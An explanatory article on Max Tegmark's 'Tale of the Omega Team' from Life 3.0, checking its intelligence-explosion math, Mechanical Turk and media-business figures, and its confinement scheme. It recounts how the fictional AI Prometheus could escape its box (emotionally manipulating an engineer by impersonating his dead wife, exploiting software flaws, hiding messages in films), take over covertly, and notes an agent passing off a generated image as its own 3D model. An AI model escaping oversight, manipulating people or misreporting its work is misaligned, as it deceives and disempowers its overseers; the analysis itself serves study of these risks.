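# The Omega Team and Prometheus: Max Tegmark's story of a confined superintelligence in Life 3.0

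## The book and its two versions of the story

"The Tale of the Omega Team" is a short story about a secret group of programmers who build a superintelligent AI, keep it off the internet and use it to take over the world. It is the prelude to Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), a popular book on the future of artificial intelligence. The book's glossary defines superintelligence as general intelligence far beyond human level, where "general" means able to accomplish virtually any goal, not just a specific one such as playing chess. Colleagues call the programmers the Omegas, and the AI is nicknamed Prometheus. In chapter 4, Tegmark retells the story with a different outcome, in which Prometheus escapes and takes over by itself.

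Tegmark is a Swedish-American physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He first became known for his work in cosmology and turned to machine learning and AI safety in the 2010s. In the spring of 2014 he founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the large-scale risks of new technology, with his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the graduate student Viktoriya Krakovna and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. In January 2015 the institute brought leading AI researchers to Puerto Rico for a closed conference on where their work was heading. Tegmark sorts opinion about superhuman AI into "digital utopians", who expect it and welcome it, "techno-skeptics", who think it is centuries off, and a "beneficial-AI movement", which thinks it may well come this century and that a good result will take work. He wrote the story as a member of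 the beneficial-AI movement, which he helped to start.

Knopf published the book in the United States in August 2017. Its title comes from a scheme in chapter 1. Bacteria are Life 1.0 because evolution fixes both their bodies and their behavior. Humans are Life 2.0 because they learn most of their behavior but cannot redesign their bodies. Life 3.0, which does not exist yet, would redesign both. The book has a prelude, eight chapters and an epilogue. Chapters 2 and 3 cover the nature of intelligence and the near-term effects of AI on law, weapons and jobs. Chapter 4 covers world takeover, and chapter 5 describes twelve possible aftermaths. The remaining chapters discuss the cosmos, goals and consciousness.

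The prelude comes before any of the book's definitions. Nautilus reprints it with small cuts as *The Last Invention of Man*. Tegmark first uses it in chapter 4, where he tells readers to reread it before he critiques and alters it.

### The two versions

In the prelude, as Nautilus prints it, the Omegas launch Prometheus, which they keep confined throughout the story, on a Friday at nine in the morning. It is best at programming AI systems and spends the day redesigning itself. By nightfall it can earn money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small digital tasks, and the team is soon taking in about $1 million a day. The Omegas spend that on computing power and start a media company to sell animated films and series that Prometheus makes. Three months after launching, the company brings in over $100 million a day. Prometheus then designs inventions, which human engineers build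 from its reports and front companies sell around the world, with part of the profit going to community jobs and services. Free news channels win the public's trust and, from about the second year, begin to steer its opinions. Parties with the Omegas' program repeatedly win elections, national governments shrink, and the Humanitarian Alliance, a charity that the Omegas' companies support, grows into a world government.

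In a footnote, Tegmark says that for simplicity he gave the story the economy and technology of his own day, although most researchers then thought human-level general AI was at least decades away. This assumption matters for anyone checking the story's numbers. He thought the plan would get easier as more services went online.

The breakout version, in chapter 4, begins with the same launch and the same box, but Tegmark tells it from Prometheus' side, where the Omegas are mainly an obstacle that slows things down. In the longest of several escapes he sketches, Prometheus imitates the dead wife of a junior Omega named Steve and talks him into connecting her old laptop. In others, it exploits a security flaw in film-playing software, or hides a puzzle in a film for a viewer to solve for prize money. Once out, Prometheus copies itself onto hacked computers, earns its first million on MTurk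 within a day and moves to a commercial cloud-computing facility. Then it does what the Omegas had been too frightened to do. It sells computer games ($250 million in the first week), hires people into front companies where most of their colleagues are simulations, fills the internet with its own writing and builds robot factories in uranium mines that nobody knows about. The takeover follows the Omegas' plan but much faster, and by the end robots are settling the Solar System.

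Some shorter variations fall between the two. In one, the Omegas' CEO uses Prometheus to run a police state. In another, armed agents who may or may not work for the government raid the headquarters and take the technology. Tegmark notes that in all these scenarios the AI goes from below human level to far above it in days, which he calls a fast takeoff, and a single person, group or machine ends up controlling the Earth, a unipolar outcome. Researchers disagree about whether either is likely, and he spends much of the remaining chapter on slower takeoffs and futures with more than one power.

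### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The Omegas' whole strategy rests on a 1965 idea from Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than itself. Those machines could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. The prelude includes Good's passage, and Nautilus keeps it in full.

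Prometheus starts out less capable than Good's definition requires. At launch it lags far behind people in many areas, and it is slightly worse than the Omegas even at programming AI. But it is much faster, and can put the equivalent of thousands of person-years into the problem in the time they take to finish an energy drink. The explosion in the story can therefore begin without superhuman judgment, given passable skill at AI design and a great deal of hardware, which is easier to accept than Good's starting point. The Omegas expect Prometheus to teach itself the other skills once it is smart enough.

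Good's reasoning leaves the pace open. A machine able to design a better one might need an afternoon for it, or thirty years. Late in chapter 4 Tegmark takes this up with two terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Optimization power is the amount of quality effort that goes into making the AI smarter, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of making progress. If I stands for the AI's intelligence, O for optimization power and R for recalcitrance, the relation is roughly

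dI/dt = O / R

Once the AI does most of the work of improving itself, O grows along with I. If O = cI, where c is a constant, and R stays fixed, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling every (R ln 2)/c units of time. Tegmark describes this case, in which anything whose power grows in proportion to its current power keeps doubling at regular intervals. If R instead rises in proportion to I, because each gain makes the next one harder, the AI improves at a constant rate and there is no explosion. Bostrom gives arguments both for recalcitrance rising and for it falling near human level, and Tegmark leaves both possibilities open.

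The story's premises keep R low. The Omegas made up for poor software with vast amounts of hardware, so Prometheus can double its ability many times by rewriting code, without waiting months for new chips. Bostrom calls this a hardware overhang. Prometheus also has a local copy of much of the web. It cannot use most of this at first, but can learn from it without delay once it is able to. Version 2.0 arrives after one hour, version 5.0 after five and version 10.0 by nightfall. New versions therefore come at a fairly steady rate, and if each multiplies ability by a similar factor, the growth is exponential.

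Tegmark also says that the intelligence explosion starts only when the machine's cost falls far below the wages of human programmers. In his example, the first human-level AI costs $1 million for each hour of human-level work. It would make headlines, but it would not improve itself, because human programmers would do the job more cheaply. He never gives a running cost for Prometheus, so the reader has to assume that it is cheap enough on Friday morning.

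### Confinement, and what came before

Good's proviso about docility leads to the second idea the story takes for granted, which is confinement, or "boxing". This means limiting an AI's contact with the outside world so that it cannot escape or act freely. In the Nautilus text, the Omegas confine Prometheus because they are unsure how its goals will change as it rewrites itself. Confinement restricts what the AI can do in pursuit of its goals but does not change the goals themselves. An AI that sends nothing out is useless, so the Omegas have to let out the films and research reports that make Prometheus worth having. Tegmark writes in chapter 5 that the more people fear a breakout, the less of the AI's technology they can use.

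People who worried about AI had been arguing for years about whether it could be kept in a box. The best-known test is a series of role-playing games that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI risk, began in 2002. He offered to play the AI himself after hearing the objection that a boxed AI would be safe because its keepers could refuse to let it out. The other player, the gatekeeper, had to talk with him by text for at least two hours and won by keeping the box shut. Yudkowsky could not offer any real-world reward for opening it. He won the first two games. Later he played three more for larger sums, winning one and losing two.

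The players kept the conversations secret, so outsiders can't tell what worked, and five games with volunteers can't show how often such persuasion would succeed. But the games are some evidence that talk alone, even from a human, can persuade someone to open the box after they have resolved to keep it shut.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a fuller precedent, a takeover in four phases. Researchers first build a "seed" AI that still depends on their help. The AI then becomes better than they are at AI design and improves itself quickly. In a covert phase, it makes a long-term plan, hides its intentions and, if it is confined, may talk or hack its way out to gather resources. Finally, it is strong enough to act openly. The breakout version follows much the same order. The prelude also has a self-improving AI and a long covert phase, but the humans do the plotting and Prometheus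 works for them.

The safe way to judge direct influence is by whom Tegmark credits. In chapter 4 he credits Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro with the argument that Prometheus would probably try to break out, which can be made without knowing its inner workings. He also credits Bostrom with the analysis of takeoff speed and the point that a fast takeoff makes a single winner more likely. He does not say that he took the stages of the takeover from *Superintelligence*. Chapter 1 includes Yudkowsky in a short list of independent thinkers who studied AI risk before most AI researchers did, but chapter 4 does not mention him. The scene with Steve resembles Yudkowsky's games, but that resemblance is the only evidence that they influenced it.

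### Why Tegmark tells the story

Tegmark begins chapter 4 by dismissing the gun-carrying robots of the *Terminator* films. He argues that a real takeover would need three steps: build human-level AI, use it to create superintelligence, and then use or unleash that superintelligence to take over the world. The last step covers both versions of the story, the one in which the Omegas use Prometheus and the one in which it breaks out.

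Tegmark gives a brief reason for taking each step seriously. No watertight argument rules out human-level AI. An AI at that level could design better ones, up to limits set by physics, which appear to lie far above human intelligence. And since humans dominate other animals by outsmarting them, something smarter could plausibly dominate humans. He admits that these reasons are "frustratingly vague", so he adds detailed scenarios. The third step needs the most detail because it rests on an analogy. Humans came to dominate tigers over many generations, in large numbers and with hands and tools, while Prometheus begins as racks of computers in a locked room. The story has to fill in the missing parts, including where the first dollar comes from and who carries out the orders.

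Tegmark puts the fastest and most dramatic scenarios first because he thinks they are among the most valuable to explore, "not because they're necessarily the most likely". He argues that unless people can convince themselves that such scenarios are extremely unlikely, they need to understand them well enough to take precautions in time. He asks readers to take the plots with a grain of salt and says they mainly show how little anyone knows.

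Each added detail, such as the films, the shell companies and the landslide elections, makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as written. The detail is therefore a good reason to write the scenario down, but not to believe it. The case for precautions requires only that some route of this general kind be open. So an episode that would not work weakens the argument if later episodes depend on it, or if the same problem would also rule out the alternatives.

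Tegmark leaves open what the Omegas want. The prelude ends with the planet under one power and a question about what, specifically, the plan is. The Nautilus text gives a few clues. The CEO picked the team for idealism as well as talent, and they joined, much as many physicists joined the Manhattan Project, because they were convinced that somebody less idealistic would otherwise get there first. Their rule brings less war and less poverty, but good works also win them votes, so these results don't reveal their goal. In chapter 4 Tegmark writes that he does not know that goal, or Prometheus' ultimate objective once it is free. He then supposes that the CEO had the aims of a Hitler or a Stalin all along and kept them to himself until he had enough power, which is consistent with almost all of the prelude as written.

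## Earning the first money on Mechanical Turk

The Omegas launch Prometheus on a Friday so that they can work undisturbed. Their families and friends think they are on a weekend company retreat. In the Nautilus text, version 2.0 is still below human level at 10 a.m., but version 5.0 far exceeds the Omegas' performance benchmarks at 2 p.m. By nightfall they decide to use version 10.0 to earn money.

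The Omega Team begins with Mechanical Turk, where customers pay anonymous workers for each job, often just a few cents. A worker might transcribe a recording, classify some images or write a description of a web page. Customers see only the finished work, so an AI that does it well can pass for a person. Version 10.0 of Prometheus can do about half of the task categories acceptably.

In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson finds it hard to believe that Prometheus learns the MTurk tasks within hours, without vast amounts of hardware or large datasets of earlier work on them. The objection about hardware doesn't fit the story, in which Prometheus fills long rows of racks in a vast room. The objection about data is stronger, because a copy of much of the web contains plenty of text and pictures but few examples of MTurk jobs together with the requester's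 verdict on them. Prometheus would have to rely mostly on requesters' written instructions to work out what they accept.

### Doubling the money every eight hours

Prometheus itself stays offline. For each category of task, the Omegas have it write a small program that can do only that kind of task. They upload the programs to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, where each runs inside a virtual machine that restricts what goes in and out. The programs work through thousands of MTurk accounts that the Omegas have quietly opened over the previous months in the names of fictitious people. For every dollar they spend on servers, the Omegas earn a little over two dollars from tasks. Amazon doesn't notice, although one of its divisions rents out the servers and another handles the payments.

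Requesters typically pay after about eight hours. The Omegas then put the money back into servers, running better programs from the latest version of Prometheus. If they start with S dollars and double their money every eight hours, then after t hours they have

S × 2^(t/8)

Money that doubles every eight hours grows by a factor of 2^(1/8), or about 1.09, each hour, which is the 9% an hour that Tegmark gives. It doubles three times a day, so it grows eightfold daily. Tegmark compares this with an ordinary investor, who might be pleased with 9% a year.

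Tegmark doesn't give the starting sum, but it can be estimated. On Sunday night the Omegas watch Prometheus' first film, and the computing for it has used up most of that day's $1 million profit from MTurk. Suppose they started on MTurk with a sum S at nightfall on Friday, 48 hours earlier. Their money doubles every eight hours, so they would have 8S after the first day and 64S after the second, which makes the second day's profit 56S. If that is $1 million, S is roughly $18,000. A few well-paid programmers could raise that much between them without asking the company's chief financial officer, which the Omegas would rather avoid. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because they had to pay for the film before they could watch it. If they needed the money eight hours sooner, they would have had to start with about $36,000.

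The result depends heavily on how quickly requesters pay. Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) describe a standard policy that gave requesters 30 days to approve or reject a finished task, after which the system approved it automatically. Many would have been quicker, but eight hours is a generous assumption for a Friday night. If payment took 24 hours, the Omegas' money would only double each day, and $18,000 would bring in about $36,000 on the second day. They would pass $1 million a day on the seventh. They would lose the Sunday film and most of a week, which would do little damage to the plan.

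### The size of the market

The bigger problem is that that much money may not have been available on MTurk. In the story, the doubling stops because the Omegas begin to run out of tasks, and they find they can't earn more than about $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, without attracting attention.

The World Bank (2015) estimated the combined yearly turnover of MTurk and its main rival, CrowdFlower, at about $120 million, including both workers' pay and the platforms' own income. The analysts assumed that the two were the same size, which leaves $60 million a year for MTurk, or about $164,000 a day. The Omegas' ceiling of $1 million a day is thus six times MTurk's entire turnover, and it counts only profit. If servers cost the Omegas half of what they take in, requesters would have to pay them $2 million a day, twelve times what they were paying for all work on the platform.

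These figures are rough, because Amazon did not publish MTurk's revenue. The World Bank's analysts copied a method from Panos Ipeirotis, a business professor at New York University who tracked the market for years, so their number is not independent of his. Ipeirotis himself would give only a range of $10 million to $150 million a year, according to Guarino's *How Many Full-Time Mechanical Turks Work for Amazon?* Even at the top of that range, about $411,000 a day, the Omegas would need more than twice the entire market to earn their million dollars a day, before paying for servers.

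MTurk could have grown by 2017, when the book came out, but probably not sixfold. *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* (Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis, 2018) reports a survey run on the platform from March 2015 to July 2017, during which the number of workers stayed fairly stable. The researchers posted a five-cent questionnaire every fifteen minutes and tracked who came back. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in the next catch. A simple version of the method gave about 12,000 workers, which was far too low because a small group of regulars answered repeatedly while most workers appeared rarely or never. After allowing for this, the team estimated that MTurk had at least 100,000 workers.

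In Tegmark's story, "tens of thousands" of people compete for tasks, which is, if anything, too few. Difallah and colleagues also estimated that about 2,450 workers were available at any given moment, but this estimate is less reliable. They multiplied the population by the average chance that a worker answers the survey in a given month. They posted one questionnaire every fifteen minutes, which limited them to about 2,900 answers a month, so the estimate may mainly reflect how often they posted.

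Mechanical Turk also had few customers. Pew Research Center counted 294 requesters who posted at least one job between December 7 and 11, 2015, an average of about 59 a day. For the site to pay out $1 million a day, those 59 would have had to spend about $17,000 each. Jobs posted on earlier days would have added to the supply, and fast, reliable workers might in time have attracted more business, but that was unlikely to happen over one weekend.

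The fictitious workers would also have trouble staying inconspicuous. Guarino reports that members of a forum for MTurk workers agreed that nobody could make more than about $20,000 a year, which is $55 a day. If every false account earned that much, the Omegas would need about 18,000 accounts to make $1 million a day, and they have only "thousands". With 5,000 accounts, each would have to make $200 a day, nearly four times what the forum thought the best human workers could earn. By 2026 Amazon's *FAQs* had sections on verifying workers' identities, both in the United States and abroad, so inventing names would not have been enough to open that many accounts.

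A more realistic weekend would bring in far less. If the categories of task that Prometheus can do account for half of MTurk's turnover, and the Omegas somehow win all of that work, they take in about $82,000 a day and spend half of it on servers. At that rate, they would need more than three weeks to pay for a film that requires nearly $1 million of computing, even if nobody noticed that human workers had lost all of those tasks.

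This does limited harm to the prelude, because the later episodes require only that the Omegas have about $1 million for computing, whether or not it comes from MTurk. The technology company they work for could supply it, since it already sells AI products and its CEO leads the project. Without MTurk they would lose some secrecy, because someone would have to explain the spending to the chief financial officer, and perhaps a few weeks. The breakout version depends more on MTurk, because Prometheus has no company behind it after it escapes. It makes its first $1 million on the platform within a day, about as much as all requesters together spent there in six days.

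Nobody can try the trade today because Amazon closed MTurk to new customers on July 30, 2026 and shut it down on September 30, after 21 years. According to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026), Amazon Web Services gave no specific reason. AI systems were by then taking over some of the simple data work that the platform had offered to people, so AI is a likely cause of the closure, though Amazon has not confirmed it.

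### AI and paid work since the book

Before MTurk closed, some of its human workers made money much as the Omegas did, by passing off a machine's work as a person's. A 2023 study found that up to 46% of MTurk workers were using AI to do their tasks, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). This is good evidence that AI could do some MTurk tasks well enough to earn money, which is the assumption Hanson doubted, though the study came six years after the book and the AI took many years of research to develop.

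In other ways these workers differed from the Omegas. They were real people with their own accounts, and the AI they used was also available to their competitors and to the requesters, who could drop the worker and use the AI directly. The Omegas can keep charging human prices for work that costs them half as much only because nobody else has Prometheus.

The Omegas would have had a better chance of earning a million dollars a day from online freelancing, where clients hire people for whole projects such as a website or a technical report. The World Bank put that market at about $1.9 billion in 2013, or $5.2 million a day, so the Omegas would have needed about a fifth of it. But freelance projects are much harder than MTurk tasks and can take days or months rather than seconds or minutes.

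The best evidence on whether AI can do such projects comes from the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a test by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale Labs, part of the company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the researchers collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, the largest freelancing platform, and kept 240. Each comes with the client's brief, the files the freelancer received, the finished work, and a record of how long it took and what it cost. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and together the projects were worth $143,991. They include architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and 3D modeling.

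An AI agent gets the brief and the files and has to produce the finished work. Three human evaluators then compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide, by majority, whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The researchers score the agents on 230 unpublished projects to keep the answers out of the models' training data.

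The first results came out in October 2025. In the original paper, *Remote Labor Index*, the agent Manus had the highest automation rate, at 2.5%. Almost half of the failures involved poor-quality work, some of it at a child's level, and more than a third involved incomplete work, such as a truncated video or missing files. The agents did best at making sound effects, logos and advertisements, writing reports and retrieving data.

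By July 2026 the top score was more than six times as high. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives the best result that month as 16.1%. Better models were only part of the reason, because the researchers also gave the new agents a full desktop computer with over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI agent to criticize drafts. They also raised the budget per project from $30 in the first tests to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, which is more expensive to run.

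Those budgets allow a rough comparison with the Omegas' return of two dollars for every dollar spent. The average RLI project was worth about $633, so an agent that succeeds 15.8% of the time would earn about $100 per attempt, assuming that its successes are worth the average amount and that clients pay nothing for failures. If it spent its whole $150 budget each time, it would lose a third of its money. To double its money, it could spend an average of no more than $50 per attempt. The researchers set the $150 limit so that most projects would finish without reaching it, so actual costs were lower, and the agent may well have made a profit on paper. But it would have earned less if its successes were concentrated among the cheaper projects, since half of all projects cost $200 or less.

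An agent could improve its return by accepting only the jobs it can do, but it would need to know which ones those are, and AI has been poor at judging this kind of work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens the finished files and inspects them as a client would. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted a crude 3D model and an attractive picture that was supposed to show the model but came from an image generator. To catch this, a judge has to open the model in the right software and look at its geometry, and AI agents are still weak at operating such software. Sticking to short jobs wouldn't help either, because the agents did no worse on projects that took humans longer.

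The Omegas' work on MTurk is easier than an agent's freelance projects. The tasks are small and come in large batches of the same kind, so the team can test each program before using it and skip the half of the categories that Prometheus can't do. The team also loses almost nothing when an image label is rejected, whereas an agent may spend $50 on a freelance project it fails.

The RLI also leaves out much of a freelancer's work, including projects that involve talking to the client or that nobody can judge until much later, such as improving a website's search ranking. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that tasks in tests like this are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not mean that AI could replace a digital profession. The Omegas don't need Prometheus to replace one, because they can deal with clients themselves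 and have it produce the work. An AI running a business by itself would have to find customers, set prices and handle complaints, and an RLI score doesn't show how well it would do those things.

In the actual freelance market, AI has changed what clients pay people for. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, published with Upwork in November 2026, describes demand shifting between kinds of work and reports that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies have an interest in good news about AI and freelancing. Still, clients who pay for more hours on these projects are hiring people to work with AI, and those freelancers are getting some of the money that the Omegas would have kept.

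One of the RLI's sample projects is close to what the Omegas want from Prometheus next. The client supplies a voiceover and asks for a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company to go with it. Newer models produce smoother animation that follows the audio better, but the Center for AI Safety says that a client would not accept even Fable 5's version as finished work. On Sunday night, two and a half days after the launch, the Omegas watch a whole film by Prometheus over beer and popcorn.

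## Confining Prometheus and selling films

Films were the Omegas' second choice. They expected to make more money from computer games and had planned how to sell them, but they had no safe way to release a game written by Prometheus.

### Pandora's Box

The Omegas confine Prometheus physically. In the Nautilus text, the server room has no internet connection, and Prometheus can only send messages and documents to a computer the team controls. The Omegas can therefore look at everything it produces before anyone outside does.

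This works for a report, which a person can read, but not for a complicated program. The Omegas can't fully understand what Prometheus's code will do, and on a computer with an internet connection it might spread itself online. They therefore run the MTurk programs only inside a virtual machine, which is software that simulates a computer. Many Mac owners use one to run Windows software.

The team builds its own virtual machine, nicknamed Pandora's Box, and leaves out almost everything a computer normally has, including the keyboard, monitor, loudspeakers and internet connection. For a transcription task, one audio file goes in and one text document comes out. The system then erases the box's entire memory and reinstalls the program, so nothing carries over to the next recording. This prevents a program that wants to escape from studying the box over many tasks and building on what it finds.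 It also prevents the program from learning from its transcription mistakes, but this matters little to the Omegas because Prometheus keeps writing better versions.

Tegmark overstates the security of the box when he compares its rules to the laws of physics, as if the software inside could no more get out than a person could travel faster than light. People wrote the virtual machine, it runs on a real computer, and a mistake in its code could give the software a way out. In 2015 the security company CrowdStrike disclosed such a mistake, named VENOM, in several widely used virtual machines. It was in the code that simulated a floppy-disk drive, which hardly anyone still needed. Pandora's Box has no such drive, and the Omegas are right to strip the machine down because this leaves fewer places for a mistake. It can't guarantee that there are none, and in chapter 4 Tegmark himself describes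 flaws in the Omegas' confinement.

### The games plan

Before the launch, the Omegas compared many ways to make money, including music, books, software, inventions and the stock market. They expected to beat other investors at trading, but new rules on derivatives limited their choices, and they thought selling their own products would earn far more.

Games looked like the best product. Prometheus could do all the programming and graphics, and it could use its copy of the web to work out what each kind of player liked. The team's benchmark was *The Elder Scrolls V: Skyrim*, a role-playing game that grossed over $400 million in its first week in 2011, by Tegmark's figure. They were confident that Prometheus could make something at least as addictive in 24 hours with $1 million of cloud computing. It would also pose as human fans and praise the game online.

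The Omegas supposed that the game would bring in $250 million in a week. That is about eight doublings of $1 million, since 2^8 = 256. With one day to make the game and seven to sell it, their money would double once a day, growing each hour by a factor of

2^(1/24) ≈ 1.03

Tegmark gives this rate as 3% an hour, a third of the rate on MTurk. But the Omegas thought games could soon earn them $10 billion without coming close to saturating the market.

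The sales estimate is optimistic. *Skyrim* was the fifth main game in a popular series, and its fans had been waiting for it. The Omegas would be selling an unknown game from an unknown company, with only a few days of fake enthusiasm to promote it. To reach $10 billion, they would need forty games that each sold as well in a week as the first, and many customers would be the same people, with limited time to play.

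The Omegas give up the plan for a different reason. A cybersecurity specialist on the team points out that a game with elaborate graphics needs full access to the player's computer hardware, so Pandora's Box can't contain it. Even if it could, a skilled player might take the game apart, discover the box and investigate what was inside. The same risk keeps the Omegas out of the rest of the software market, which Tegmark values at hundreds of billions of dollars.

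They look instead for products that are valuable, purely digital and easy for people to understand, such as films. Making a film also takes code written by Prometheus, mainly for ray tracing, which produces images by calculating the paths of light. But that code runs in boxes on rented servers and finishes before anyone buys the film. The customer receives only pictures and sound and, unlike someone who buys a game, doesn't have to run Prometheus' code at home.

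The Omegas can watch a whole film before they release it. They can see the plot and the jokes this way, but not every bit in a file of several gigabytes, so a film gives Prometheus much more room to hide something than a short transcript does.

### From one film to a media company

On Sunday morning Prometheus is still bad at making films because it hasn't learned how, which Tegmark compares to the director James Cameron at birth. It learns by watching films. It takes about a minute to watch a two-hour film and read any book it was based on and all its online reviews, so it can get through a few hundred films in an afternoon. It becomes good at predicting what reviews a film will get and how much different audiences will like it. The Omegas conclude that it will recognize success in its own work.

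An AI with this skill can judge and improve its own drafts without asking anyone, which helps explain how it learns so fast. But it learned to make these predictions from films made by people. If it then searches for the films with the highest predicted scores, it may find some that it wrongly predicts audiences will like. The Omegas' only check before they go ahead is to watch the first film themselves. It is an animated fantasy-comedy in the style of Disney's *Frozen*, and some of the Omegas cry at the end.

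Their website opens the following Friday, one week after Prometheus is launched. It resembles Netflix, but every series is new. Most episodes last 45 minutes and end in a way that makes people want to watch the next one. The first episode of each series is free and the others cost 49 cents, with a discount for a whole series. The site opens with three series of three episodes each, so a customer who bought everything would spend $2.94. Prometheus adds episodes daily, and within a month the site has dozens of series in all the major languages. Characters who speak Italian also have Italian mouth movements and hand gestures.

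The company takes in $10 million a day within a month of launch and over $100 million a day after three months. If all of this revenue comes from episodes sold at 49 cents, the company sells about 20 million episodes a day at first and about 200 million later. The higher rate amounts to $36.5 billion a year.

In Tegmark's story, the Omegas overtake Netflix after two months. The real Netflix had revenue of $11.69 billion in 2017, according to the Los Angeles Times. In its annual report for that year, Netflix reported over 117 million memberships and more than 140 million hours of viewing a day.

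| | Omegas after one month | Omegas after three months | Netflix in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per day | $10 million | $100 million | $32 million |
| Revenue per year at that rate | $3.65 billion | $36.5 billion | $11.69 billion |
| Hours watched per day | 15 million (paid) | 153 million (paid) | 140 million |
| Revenue per hour watched | 65 cents | 65 cents | 23 cents |

The story's figures are consistent. If revenue grows tenfold in two months at a steady rate, it doubles about every 18 days and reaches about $32 million a day halfway through. Netflix took in almost exactly that much, so the Omegas do catch up with it at about the two-month mark.

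The price is harder to believe. Tegmark describes the site as cheaper than the competition, but its customers pay nearly three times as much per hour as Netflix's. The average Netflix membership accounted for about 1.2 hours of viewing a day, or 48 episodes of 45 minutes a month. Those episodes would cost about $23 on the Omegas' site, while Netflix received $8 or $9. The site would save money only for people who watch little, but an addictive series attracts heavy viewers. The discounts would help, but the company would then have to sell even more than 200 million episodes a day.

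It would also need customers very quickly. If each paying customer bought two episodes a day, the Omegas would need 100 million customers after three months. Netflix reached 117 million memberships about ten years after it started streaming. In Tegmark's account, many viewers prefer the shows to Hollywood's most expensive productions, and near-zero production costs leave the Omegas plenty of money for advertising. The cost advantage is real. In the last quarter of 2016, Netflix (2018) made an operating profit of $154 million on revenue of $2,478 million, or about 6%. A rival that got its shows almost for free could keep a far larger share of its revenue, or spend the money on finding viewers.

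### What confinement costs

The Omegas give up income for safety by choosing films over games, and the story's figures allow a rough estimate of how much. If they had released one game a day and each had earned $250 million in a week, forty games would have brought in $10 billion in under seven weeks. At the growth rate in the story, the media company takes in about $2.5 billion in its first three months. If revenue then stayed at $100 million a day, the total would pass $10 billion about five and a half months after launch. Confinement therefore delays the first $10 billion by about four months, or by less if revenue keeps growing or the games would have sold worse than planned.

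The Omegas can spare four months because their plan takes years and nobody else has anything like Prometheus. A team with a close competitor would be in a harder position, because a competitor willing to sell games could earn billions of dollars first and spend them on computing power. Each week of caution would make the less careful team more likely to win. Tegmark leaves this pressure out of the prelude, where the Omegas discuss the risk once, take the specialist's advice and still get rich.

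The size of the loss also depends on what the AI is good at. Prometheus can make films that people love, so the Omegas have a safe product that sells nearly as well as the dangerous one. If it could only write software, the same rule would have left them with MTurk. When Prometheus is free in chapter 4, it immediately returns to the plan to sell games.

### The invented studios

The Omegas have to explain where all these shows come from. Their media company, which has no public connection with them, claims to buy most of its content from independent producers, typically high-tech startups in low-income regions. Its slogan is "Channeling the world's creative talent." The Omegas place these invented suppliers in cities that few curious journalists will visit, such as Tiruchchirappalli in southern India and Yakutsk in Siberia. They hire people there only for marketing and administration, and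 these employees tell anyone who asks that the production team works somewhere else and isn't giving interviews.

The Omegas start with animation to protect their secret, because viewers of a realistic film would ask who the actors were. Prometheus soon learns to simulate people who look real, but the team still keeps to cartoons and semi-realistic characters.

The company's success makes people suspicious, and some speculate that it has strong AI. The Omegas respond with a disinformation campaign that costs a small fraction of their revenue. Spokespeople in a new Manhattan office elaborate on the cover story, and the company hires real screenwriters around the world, who know nothing about Prometheus, to develop new series. The network of subcontractors is so confusing that most employees assume others are doing the bulk of the work. The Omegas also build their own data centers through shell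 companies, because huge cloud-computing bills would draw attention. The staff there believe they are running an ordinary commercial service.

The cover story would probably satisfy a journalist who phoned to check it, but professional animators would be harder to convince. An animated series normally takes a large crew many months, and crews move from studio to studio, so animators would expect to know somebody who had worked on one of these dozens of shows. Each invented supplier would also need bank accounts, contracts and tax records. Tegmark calls the campaign only "fairly successful", but the Omegas can tolerate some disbelief as long as suspicion stays vague until they are too rich to stop.

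### AI-made films and series by late 2026

By late 2026 many companies were openly selling series made with AI. Most of these were micro-dramas, which are serials made for phones with episodes a few minutes long. Like the Omegas' series, they used cliffhangers to get viewers to pay for the next episode.

Production had become about as cheap as in the story. *AI-Generated Microdramas Are Real* (Patton, 2026) gives a cost of $20,000 for an hour of content. At that price, one of the Omegas' 45-minute episodes would cost $15,000 and pay for itself after about 31,000 sales at 49 cents. *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that some Chinese micro-dramas cost as little as $3,000 each.

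A few AI micro-dramas have earned money faster than the Omegas hoped to do with games. *The Persian Revenge* cost $443 to make and took in more than $500,000 within 72 hours, according to *Romance and suspense are carrying Chinese AI micro-dramas abroad. What comes next?* (Huang, 2026). That is ten doublings in three days, compared with eight in eight days under the games plan. But the $443 covers only production, and the report does not deduct advertising or the platform's share from the revenue. The drama was also an exceptional success, and its makers could not expect the same rate of return if they reinvested $500,000.

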